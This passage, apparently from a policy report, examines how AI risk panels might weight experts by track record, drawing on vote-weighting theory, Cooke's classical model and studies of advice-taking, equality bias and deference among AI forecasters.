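Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that each member has their own probability p of being right, independently of the others. If the true answer is yes, the chance of a particular set of votes is the product of p for each member who voted yes and 1 − p for each member who voted no. If the true answer is no, the yes voters contribute 1 − p and the no voters contribute p. The panel should choose the answer that makes the actual votes more likely.

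Dividing one product by the other leaves a factor of p/(1 − p) for each yes voter and the inverse for each no voter, and taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. The panel should therefore give each member a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman worked out what it means for small groups in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984).

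| How often a member is right | Weight | Worth how many 60% members |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 |

A member who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because the panel does better by counting her vote for the opposite side. A member's weight depends only on her own accuracy, but her influence also depends on the other members' weights. If three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best one outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, any two members outweigh the third, and a simple majority becomes the best rule.

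If one mistake is worse than the other, the weights stay the same but the threshold changes. A panel that considers missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm should require less than half of the total weight to issue an alert. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the rule from votes to other judgements, such as stated probabilities, when members' judgements are independent.

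### Nine advisers

Suppose nine advisers answer yes/no questions independently. The leader is right 70% of the time, and the other eight are each right 60% of the time. An official who always follows the leader is therefore right 70% of the time. A simple majority of the nine is right 75.7% of the time, because at least five advisers have to be wrong at once for the panel to be wrong. The best weighting counts the leader's vote as 2.1 ordinary votes, and the panel is then right 76.0% of the time.

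The weights add so little because they change the result only when the leader and three others disagree with the remaining five. Weighting then gives the decision to the leader's side instead of the majority. This happens on about 17% of questions, and the leader's side is right in 50.9% of those cases, barely better than chance.

If the leader was just lucky and all nine advisers are 60% accurate, a majority is right 73.3% of the time, a panel that gives the leader 2.1 votes is right 69.6% of the time, and an official who follows the leader is right 60.0% of the time. Giving the leader extra weight gains 0.3 percentage points if the record reflects skill and loses 3.7 if it reflects luck. The secretariat should add that weight only if it is at least 92% sure that the leader is 70% accurate rather than 60%. As the previous section showed, the best of nine equally accurate advisers would score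 about 72% over 38 questions by luck alone.

Weighting votes helps much more when members differ widely in skill. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five whose members are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A majority vote of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either 90% member alone, while the best weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under that vote, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Members of an AI panel are probably closer in skill than that, though nobody has measured it.

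### When advisers make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. By the same arithmetic, a majority vote among 59 such people, each right 60% of the time, would be right about 94% of the time. A real panel of that size won't reach 94%, because its members share many of their mistakes.

Suppose four of the eight ordinary advisers rely on the same report and always give the same answer. Each is still right 60% of the time, but a majority of the nine is right only 63.2% of the time, which is worse than the leader alone. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such a bloc as a single voter. If the secretariat does this and applies the best weights, the panel is right 74.0% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from counting the bloc once. If the leader, the bloc and each of the other four advisers had one equal vote, with a coin toss to settle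 ties, the panel would be right 71.1% of the time.

For numerical estimates, a second expert adds little if they tend to make the same errors as the first. Suppose two unbiased experts each have a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 7.1 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 9.5 points. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula for how many independent experts a correlated panel is worth: J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, nine members are worth 2.6 independent experts and 60 members are worth 3.2. No panel with that correlation, however large, is worth more than about 3.3.

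*Optimal Forecasting Groups* models forecasters as belonging to types, with members of the same type sharing more of their errors. Most members of a small group should come from the most accurate type, but in a large group the type whose members share the fewest errors should dominate, even if another type is more accurate. The UN and EU panels, with 40 and 60 members, look large in this sense, so they may gain more from members whose mistakes differ than from members with slightly better scores.

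Equal weighting is also harder to beat than it looks. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), a study of professional economic forecasters, cites a result that equal weights are best when all the forecasters' errors are equally correlated. The result also requires the errors to be about the same size. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, point out that a simple average varies less than a weighted average whose weights are fitted to past data. Fitted weights reflect luck in that data as well as skill.

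### Cooke's classical model

The most thoroughly tested way of weighting experts by performance comes from expert elicitation, a set of formal procedures for getting numerical judgements from experts and combining them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed this method, the "classical model", in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Cooke (2016) describes the method in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

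1. Analysts write the questions that decision makers care about, and also some test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts know them or soon will.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. The numbers mark out four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
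3. The analysts compute a calibration score. They count the share s of true answers that fell into each interval, compare it with the expected share p, and calculate 2N × Σ s ln(s/p) for N test questions. A standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) turns this into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
4. They compute an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with a broad range that covers everybody's answers. It does not depend on the truth.
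5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and set it to zero if her calibration is below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions.
6. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the real questions.

The calibration score falls sharply as an expert's ranges miss the truth more often. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten test questions, her misses are split evenly between the two ends, and the other answers fall evenly around her middle values. Her calibration score is about 0.83 with two misses, 0.10 with four and 0.002 with six. Information scores vary far less, so calibration mostly determines the weights, and information matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

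The cut-off can give an expert with good scores a weight of zero. Cooke says this means that a smaller group already covers what she contributed, not that the analysts have rejected her. This is a reasonable way to get the best combined estimate, but a panel that wants to hear from its dissenters should not ignore what someone said because her weight is zero.

The classical model can also rank experts differently from a Brier score. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, compared two imaginary experts who forecast rain on 1,000 days, both using every probability from 5% to 95% equally often. The first was perfectly calibrated, so when she said 35%, it rained 35% of the time. When the second gave less than 50% it never rained, and when he gave more it always did. Cooke calls him "wildly inaccurate statistically", but his Brier score is better than hers, at 0.08 against 0.17. His forecasts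 are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but an official who needs to know whether a risk is 5% or 25% needs forecasters like her. A secretariat therefore has to decide what it wants from its experts before it scores them.

### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) pooled 49 studies done since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a statistician would reject their stated probabilities at the usual 5% level.

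They also tested whether luck alone could explain the differences between experts. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each invented expert had a random mix of the panel's answers and no lasting skill. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck may fully explain the differences in about a fifth of panels. The results are good evidence that some experts are better than others at saying how uncertain they are.

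They then used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies because it gave narrower ranges. Its average calibration score was slightly worse, 0.43 against 0.54, but neither is bad, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. With performance weighting, officials would get a more precise answer that is about as trustworthy.

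Officials who want only a single best estimate gain less from performance weighting. Most people simply average the experts' middle values, which produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining everybody's whole distributions at equal weights. Equal weighting's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than performance weighting's, and the analysts seem to have set the weights on the same questions that they scored, which favours performance weighting. Most of the improvement over simple averaging came from asking experts for ranges and combining their whole distributions. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. The average of their middle values was 533, while both ways of combining their distributions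 came close to 200.

### The dispute over testing the weights

A method that weights experts by their answers to test questions will naturally look good on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well it does on other questions, and whether it gives experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on each question. To test the first, he removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. He compared equal weighting to an index fund, which stock-market gurus never seem able to beat.

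Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert says heads has an 80% chance, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the two get equal weight. If the analysts remove one tail, the remaining record has one extra head, and the expert who expected heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analysts test it on the tail they removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the method always shifts weight towards the expert who thought the removed result less likely.

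Cooke instead split the test questions of 13 large studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke later tested 33 newer studies, using 80% of each study's questions to set the weights, and performance weighting won in 26. It had won in 32 when they scored it on the same questions that set the weights, so Clemen was right that the original figures overstated its advantage. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, then no significant difference in a larger set of 40, though Colson and Cooke say that some of those figures do not match the standard software's results.

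The replies come mostly from the method's inventor and his collaborators, and the combined score they use is the one the method tries to maximise. A test by Eggstaff and colleagues partly addresses this. They tried nearly every way of dividing the questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting's middle estimate was closer to the truth than equal weighting's in 74% of 75 million predictions. Weighting by tested calibration probably helps a typical technical panel somewhat.

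It is much harder to say whether a particular set of weights is right. The 33 studies used between 7 and 17 test questions each, and in 12 of them performance weighting gave all the weight to one person. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights on every possible set of 13 of these questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight got no weight with some sets and all of it with others, so the choice of questions could decide whose view became the panel's. Cooke and colleagues concede that their tests support the method, but not any specific set of weights. In a study of surgical procedures, equal weighting did better than performance weighting, however many questions the analysts used to set the weights.

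### Test questions for AI risk

A big advantage of the classical model for an AI panel is that the secretariat can use test questions whose answers already exist, instead of waiting years for members' predictions to come true. The EU's AI Office could ask members for ranges on the results of model evaluations it has not yet published, or on the number of serious incidents developers reported last quarter. Members might need an afternoon to answer ten such questions.

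Preparing the test questions would take longer. Cooke and colleagues say that good test questions require deep knowledge of the field, and that in the ice sheet study it took longer to agree on the best set than to write the questions. Test questions also have to resemble the real ones, and the most important questions about AI risk, such as how often humans lose control of systems more capable than themselves, don't closely resemble any with known answers.

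Cooke's supporters could reply that other fields have this problem too. Experts on ice sheets answer test questions about things scientists have already measured before they estimate sea levels many decades ahead, because the real answers will arrive too late. The supporters would be partly right, since a member whose 90% ranges miss half of last year's evaluation results probably overstates her certainty about other things too, and officials should treat her narrow range for 2035 with suspicion. However, good calibration about benchmark scores does not show that somebody understands how institutions would respond to a crisis. Weights from test questions therefore seem justified for estimates about the next year or two, but given the results of the 2022 tournament, they are unlikely to settle an argument about the end of the century.

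### Averaging a small group of the best

Officials can also use track records to pick a few good forecasters and average their forecasts equally. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early version of an article published in 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) recommend averaging the top three to six. The single best forecaster is hard to identify. For example, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005, but for the next six months his growth forecast ranked 34th and his inflation forecast 32nd. Several good forecasters are easier to find because they need only be better than average, and averaging partly cancels out their errors.

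Mannes and colleagues tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The small groups consistently beat the single best member and did at least as well as the average of everybody. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports that when the researchers ranked the economists on the previous five quarters, the average of the ten best was more accurate than that of the whole crowd, and adding more people made it worse.

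By majority vote, all nine advisers together are right 75.7% of the time, the leader and four others 71.7%, and the leader and two others 69.6%. The smaller groups do worse because the eight other advisers are equally good, so leaving any of them out only wastes their votes. If four of the eight were guessing, all nine together would be right 66.2% of the time, while the leader and the other four would still be right 71.7%. Choosing a smaller group therefore helps by removing weak members, if the panel has some and the record can identify them.

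The evidence from forecasting platforms is mixed. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) advises managers to find and use small, select crowds. But the forum post *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared the top 5 to 30 forecasters on Metaculus with everyone else, and slightly favoured the larger crowd.

Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, scored people by how much each one improved the group's forecast. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, weights based on this contribution beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. The approach suits a panel that cares about dissent because it gives a high score to somebody who is right when the others are wrong. Somebody who always agrees with an accurate majority gets a low contribution score despite earning a good Brier score.

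### Weights before and after members speak

The formulas above assume that the secretariat collects members' judgements privately and applies the weights afterwards. Nearly all the evidence for Cooke's model also comes from experts who answered before anybody had calculated a weight. If the secretariat shows members the weights first, some may copy the top-ranked member, and the votes are then no longer independent.

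The table shows how copying affects the nine advisers. In the middle column each adviser has one vote. In the right-hand column the secretariat, unaware that anyone has copied, also gives the leader 2.1 votes.

| Advisers who copy the leader | Equal votes | Leader's vote weighted as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| One | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Two | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Three | 71.6% | 70.0% |
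| Four | 70.0% | 70.0% |

One copier does no harm under equal votes, because the leader then effectively has two votes, close to the ideal 2.1. With four copiers the leader's bloc has a majority, and the other four advisers cannot change the outcome. If the secretariat also gives the leader's vote extra weight, it counts the same record twice, and three copiers are enough for the leader to decide the outcome.

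The EU panel cannot weight votes on a qualified alert, because the regulation counts each member equally. But its secretariat could collect members' probability estimates before the meeting and give the AI Office a weighted estimate, an unweighted one and the individual numbers.

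## What panel members do when they see who has been right

If enough members copy a top-ranked colleague, the panel's votes get worse, as the nine-adviser example showed. But members might not copy anyone. In most laboratory studies, people pay too little attention to others' opinions, and a published record might simply correct that.

### How far people move towards advice

To measure how much people follow advice, psychologists usually ask a volunteer to estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, then show her an adviser's estimate and let her revise her own. They then work out how much of the gap between the two estimates she closed. If she first said 100 km, the adviser said 200 km and she settled on 139 km, she gave the advice a weight of 39%.

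Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that participants moved, on average, 39% of the way towards the advice. An influential 2006 review had put the figure at 20% to 30%, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). When two people are equally good at estimating, the best weight is 50%, so people tend to trust themselves too much.

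Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute people's tendency to favour their own opinion over an adviser's to their knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's. This tendency hurts accuracy more as the number of advisers grows. Yaniv et al. (2012) pointed out that people give all the other opinions together about the same weight, whether there are two, four or eight. A panel member who treated eight equally able colleagues this way would give her own opinion more than half the weight, when it deserves a ninth.

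People also tend to give less weight to another person's answer when it is far from their own. In one study in *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011), 33 pairs of Israeli business students estimated figures such as what an average family spends on food. They moved 30% of the way towards their partners' answers, and were more likely to favour their own when the two were unusually far apart. Splitting the difference would help most on those questions, because the truth is most likely to lie between the two answers.

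Averaging doesn't help if both people make the same mistake. Minson and her colleagues also studied long-standing ballroom partners, who both overrated their own performances. Their estimates did not become more accurate after they consulted each other.

### What a label does

People give more weight to advisers who sound good. Bailey and colleagues found that volunteers moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. With other factors accounted for, only the description predicted the weight people gave the advice, and the advice's actual accuracy made no separate difference. A misleading description would therefore probably move people about as much as an accurate one.

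Suppose a member's estimates typically miss by 10 points and her mistakes are unrelated to her adviser's. The table shows how far off she would be after taking advice with the weights Bailey and colleagues found.

| Adviser's typical error | Neutral description (37%) | Described as an expert (48%) | Best possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 points | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
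| 20 points | 9.7 | 10.9 | 8.9 |

The label helps the member a lot if the adviser deserves it, does no harm if she is only as good as the member, and hurts only if she is much worse. Publishing records therefore looks like a good idea from the member's point of view.

Suppose a panel has nine equally good members, each of whom typically misses by 10 points, and the secretariat averages their estimates. If nobody has seen a ranking, the average typically misses by 3.3 points. If the other eight first move 48% of the way towards whoever tops the ranking, each of them makes her own estimate more accurate, but the panel's average typically misses by 5.6 points because the leader's estimate now has more than half the weight.

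Even when the top-ranked member really is the most accurate, the panel gains almost nothing if the others move toward her answer. If she typically misses by 5 points and the others by 10, the panel's average misses by 3.2 points when nobody moves and 3.1 when everybody does. Members' reluctance to move, which psychologists treat as a mistake, is useful to a panel whose secretariat will average the answers anyway.

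Members of an AI panel might move further than 48%, or less far. When volunteers knew nothing useful about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of share prices. Many of an AI panel's questions are uncertain, so its members might move further. But most of these volunteers were not experts, and the advice came through a computer in 111 of the 129 data sets and face to face in only two. Hardly any of this evidence shows how specialists respond to a top-ranked colleague in person.

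Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and their findings imply that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This is a problem for forecasters, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong one time in ten when she says 90%. If colleagues remember the one miss, they will trust her less than her record deserves.

### Treating unequal partners as equals

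People who have to decide together make a related mistake, which psychologists call *equality bias*. They treat each other as equals even when one of them is much better. Mahmoodi and colleagues tested for this with 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China (Medical Xpress, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions*, 2015). The men worked in pairs, separated by a screen. A faint target appeared in one of two short intervals, and each man said which interval it was and how confident he was. If they disagreed, one of them, picked at random, decided for both. Each pair did this 256 times.

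When partners disagreed, the better one was right about 70% of the time. But when the better partner had the final say, they deferred to the weaker one more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner deferred only about half the time. The results were similar in all three countries.

The better partner should have given way 30% of the time, as the university's press release suggests, only if he could tell in which 30% of disagreements the other man was right. If he couldn't, he should never have given way, and the pair would have settled 70% of its disagreements correctly. If the men's choices had been unrelated to who was right, the pairs would have settled only about 54% correctly when the better man decided and 50% when the weaker one did. The real pairs may have done better, because the men could use each other's stated confidence.

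Some researchers think people behave this way to avoid conflict or to share the blame for a bad decision. According to the review *Making better decisions in groups*, group members also tend to match each other's confidence, which makes differences in ability even harder to see.

Another explanation is that confidence mixes up the strength of the evidence with the reliability of the person judging it. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, pairs with similar eyesight did better than their better member did alone, while pairs with very different eyesight didn't. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains this by supposing that people share only the strength of what they saw divided by how unreliable their eyesight is. A man with sharp eyes who saw a slight difference and a man with poor eyes who thought he saw a big one would then both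 say they were fairly sure, and their partners couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Panels have a good reason to publish track records. When a panel member says she is fairly sure that a model is dangerous, her colleagues cannot separate what she has seen from how reliable she is. With a record of her past judgements, they could see how reliable she is.

People often don't use information about who has been right. Mahmoodi and colleagues showed some pairs how well each partner was doing throughout the test, but the partners still gave each other roughly equal say. Paying them for correct decisions didn't change this, and neither did secretly making the task harder for the weaker partner.

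Minson and colleagues got a similar result with 38 pairs of students who answered ten factual questions. They gave some pairs the right answer after each question, so partners could see who had been closer. Those students moved 27.5% of the way towards their partners' answers, against 26.6% for students who never learned the right answers. Ten answers are too few to judge reliably who is better, as the earlier figures on luck showed, so the students may have been right to ignore the feedback. The men who worked together 256 times had less reason to ignore theirs.

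The order of private judgment and discussion may matter too. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs searched a display for a target. When they decided privately before negotiating, they gave the weaker partner's judgment too much weight. When they negotiated immediately, the more reliable partner appropriately dominated. This is a problem for an AI panel, because asking members for private estimates first is the obvious way to stop them copying each other. A secretariat could avoid the problem by weighting the estimates itself instead of leaving that to the discussion.

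Minson and colleagues found that pairs who agreed on an answer through discussion were more accurate than pairs who exchanged numbers until they converged. The difference was clearest when both partners had erred in the same direction. Averaging could not fix such errors, so the partners had to work out whose answer was better. In another of their studies, partners changed their answers more, and became more accurate, when they asked about each other's reasons than when they explained their own.

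### Groups that saw everybody's scores

The best evidence in favour of showing scores comes from *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020), which reports two online experiments with 719 and 702 paid volunteers, most of them in groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, everyone estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, a number that measures how closely two quantities go together. All 12 plots in a round had the same true correlation, but some were much harder to read because they had fewer points, outliers or a curved pattern. Nobody knew whether their own plot was one of the hard ones.

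A round had four steps:

1. Each person made a guess alone.
2. Each person saw the guesses of up to three others, and could revise their own while watching those people revise theirs.
3. After the final guesses, people learned how well they had done, and in some groups how well everybody had done.
4. In most groups, people could then choose which three others to follow in the next round.

Each person kept the same quality of plot for ten rounds. At round 11 the researchers reshuffled the plots without telling anybody. A person who had been reading clear plots might now get bad ones, and the people following them had to notice. The researchers also analyzed rounds 6 to 10 and 16 to 20 separately, when groups had had time to adapt. The table shows how much each change lowered the error of the group's average answer.

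| Change | All 20 rounds | Once groups had adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to follow, instead of having fixed contacts | 18% | 40% |
| Seeing one's own score, instead of no scores | 11% | 29% |
| Seeing everybody's scores, instead of only one's own | 16% | 29% |

The 11% could be due to chance, but the other figures are statistically significant. Once they had adapted, groups that saw everybody's scores made roughly half the error of groups that saw none. Groups whose members saw only their own scores got about half of that improvement, so a secretariat might get a good part of the benefit by telling each member her score in private, without publishing a ranking.

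Seeing scores changed who had influence. In groups that saw everybody's scores, the correlation between a person's score and their number of followers was 0.62, compared with 0.30 when people saw only their own scores and 0.20 when they saw none. Over time, people increasingly followed those with the clearest plots. After the plots were reshuffled, they spread their follows a little more widely, then concentrated them on the people who now had the clearest plots.

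People tended to keep their first guess on a given round when it was right and change it when it was wrong, so they were not simply copying the leader. In the groups with full scores, seeing others' guesses reduced errors by 12% even for the people who made the best first guesses. In the first experiment, the average guess of a group whose members could choose whom to follow had a 16% lower error than the best member of a group whose members worked alone.

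These results are the strongest reason to think that a ranking could help a panel. Groups whose members made independent first guesses, could choose whom to follow and received regular scores did better than people working alone or in fixed networks.

### Why an AI panel rarely gets feedback like this

The volunteers learned their scores straight after each round. The scores were exact because the researchers had made the plots and knew the true correlations. They were also relevant, because a person with a good score had a clear plot and would keep getting clear ones at least until round 11. Following a high scorer therefore meant following somebody with better information.

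An AI panel would have trouble meeting any of these conditions. The groups took about five rounds to adapt. If a panel scored its members every three months, five rounds would take 15 months, and members of the EU panel serve for only two years. Each round would also be less informative, because one resolved question about AI reveals very little about an expert, while one exact answer about a scatter plot reveals a good deal about how clear the plot was.

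In a computer simulation by Almaatouq and colleagues, adding noise to the scores shrank the groups' advantage until they did no better than the average of people working alone. The result may be worse with a published ranking, because everyone on a panel would see the same list. If luck put somebody at the top, all the members might turn to the same wrong person. In the nine-member calculation above, that made the panel's average considerably worse than if nobody had moved.

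Relevance is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the panel member with the best record may not be the one who best understands the question. An expert who predicted last year's AI benchmark scores well may know nothing about the incident the panel is discussing today, while a colleague with a mediocre record may have run the tests.

Panel members' access to information can also change, as it did in round 11. A researcher who leaves an AI company for a university no longer sees unreleased models, but she keeps the record she earned when she did. In the simulations, groups that quickly changed whom they followed did better when information shifted often, and slower groups did better when it shifted rarely because they had longer to learn who was good. This suggests that a panel should give recent scores more weight, since AI changes quickly, but using only recent scores would mean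 judging people on fewer questions, so luck would matter more.

The researchers warn that small changes in how participants see the situation, what they are paid or who they are can change the outcome, and that practical conclusions would need much more realistic experiments. Their volunteers were strangers doing a task that needs no training, and none had defended their estimates of the correlation in print.

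### The sweets in the jar

*Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?* (King et al., 2012) is often cited for the idea that following successful people is safe. In the study, 429 people guessed the number of sweets in a jar. Some guessed without help, while others first saw the previous person's guess, the average of earlier guesses, a random earlier guess, or the best guess so far.

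The jar held 752 sweets. Yong (2011), in *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, reported the median guess in each group:

| What people saw | Median guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 751 | 0.1% too low |
| The previous, average or random guess | 882 to 1,109 | 17% to 47% too high |
| The best guess so far | 795 | 6% too high |

Seeing the best guess stopped people from making wildly high guesses, and groups of 10 did about as well as groups of 70. But those who saw nothing had the most accurate median. In this experiment, good information did less damage than bad information, but it did not appear to improve on independent guesses.

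As Yong noted, King could show people the best guess only because he already knew the answer. A panel facing an open question can only identify who gave the best answers to earlier ones. That person's opinion could be anywhere between the "best guess" and the "random guess" in King's experiment, depending on how well her record predicts her accuracy on new questions. After a few dozen questions about AI, her opinion might be closer to the random guess than most readers of the ranking would think.

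### When one person becomes central

Whether a very influential member helps also depends on how the group's first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people, in 99 groups, estimated quantities before and after hearing from each other. They found that very influential members helped on questions where most first estimates were low and a few were enormous, but made things worse when the estimates were spread evenly.

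Suppose nine panel members estimate how many serious AI incidents companies will report next year, and the true number turns out to be 20. Eight of them say 10, 12, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30 and 40, and the ninth says 1,000, so the average is about 130. Now suppose one member, picked at random, gets a third of the influence over the panel's answer, and the average of all nine gets the rest. Eight times out of nine, that member is one of the eight, and the answer falls to between 90 and 100, which is closer to 20 but still far off. If it is the ninth member, the answer rises to about 420.

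If the nine estimates had instead run evenly from 12 to 28, their average would have been exactly right, and a central figure could only have moved it away from the truth or left it unchanged. In the first case, the secretariat could simply have used the median of the nine estimates, which is 20. A panel that uses medians doesn't need a central figure to protect it from wild guesses.

Estimates of quantities and dates often have long tails. In the comments under the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines*, a reader points out that one well-known forecaster's range for the arrival of artificial superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195, leaving out the most extreme 10% at each end. But probabilities can't go above 100%. If members put the chance of serious harm from a model between 30% and 70%, their estimates can't have a long tail, and the reanalysis suggests that a central figure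 would do more harm than good.

Small risks are an awkward case. Suppose most members put the chance of a disaster at 1% and two put it at 40%. This looks like a long tail, and a central figure from the majority would pull the panel back towards 1%. In the researchers' model that improves the estimate, because extreme estimates are usually errors. But on an AI panel, the two members at 40% may have made a mistake or may have seen something alarming, and nobody should use a ranking to quiet them before finding out which.

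The model is too pessimistic about rankings in one respect, because it picks the central person at random, whereas a ranking would probably pick someone a bit better than average. Panels that don't publish rankings also have central figures. As the researchers point out, some members have more influence because they talk more, are more persuasive or are harder to persuade. A panel may therefore gain if a ranking makes its most accurate member the central figure instead of its most talkative one, even if having no central figure would be better still.

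### The people who don't move

A group that looks more united after discussion may not be any better informed. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed an experiment in which 144 people, in groups of 12, answered questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. After people saw everyone else's answers, the spread of answers (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about a third, but the typical answer stayed about as wrong as before. An official who saw only the second set of answers might mistake the greater agreement for better evidence.

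Madirolas and de Polavieja then looked at the people who had barely changed their answers. The border is 734 km long. The whole group's combined estimate was 302 km, while the estimate from those who resisted influence was 714 km. Resistance to influence helped identify the better answers, but stated confidence did not. The method needs no track records, only one answer from each person before the discussion and one after it.

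The border question is the most striking example, and the researchers chose the cut-off between resisters and others using answers from the same experiment, which tends to make a method look better than it is. People can also be stubborn for bad reasons. Still, the result fits a 2020 finding by Almaatouq and colleagues that accurate people were less willing to change their guesses. A published ranking would put the most pressure on low-ranked members to change their answers, and would make it harder to tell when they hold firm because they know something.

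### Whom AI specialists follow

There is much less evidence about deference among people who work on AI. In October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, 91 users of two online forums where people discuss AI risk answered a survey about AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will transform the world. The survey asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the subject.

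Nobody had ranked these people by track record. The survey didn't ask why respondents deferred to the people they named, but it grew out of a forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. That post gave an example of an honest answer in which somebody defers to Cotra for her effort, "because she seems to have thought the most about it". Respondents gave Metaculus, which does score its predictions, less weight than the survey's organiser had expected.

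There was probably more deference than the answers show. One respondent wrote afterwards that they had probably put down their own "inside view", when they really had confusion and beliefs picked up from people around them. They added that even when they thought they had their own view, it owed a lot to the dates given by Cotra and another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. The organiser also suspected that some of the less famous people on the list were deferring to the more famous ones. If so, several apparently separate sources relied on the same few people.

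The survey shows that people who care a lot about thinking for themselves may not know how much of their opinion is their own, even on a subject they follow closely. But it is four years old and covers a small group of volunteers from a community that was unusually willing to discuss whom they trusted, so it can't show how 40 scientists appointed by the UN would behave.

A commenter on *Broad timelines* gave a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The commenter said these numbers were closer to their own view than to the one they would hold after taking other experts into account, and that they usually reported it this way "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other experts into account would have made their range a little wider and their median a little later. A panel could ask its members for forecasts both before and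 after they take other experts into account.

The same discussion includes an example of a group that chose to follow one person. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, took its date from project leader Kokotajlo, whose median forecast was 2027 when the team started writing. He later moved to 2028, but by then changing the nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. According to a reader in the discussion, another author had a median of 2031.

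One of Kokotajlo's co-authors defended the decision in the comments, saying that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view and that giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee. The others thought 2027 was plausible enough that they were happy to help. The co-author said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between their views, but they hadn't really considered it, partly because Kokotajlo was leading the project.

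## How following earlier speakers hides what others know

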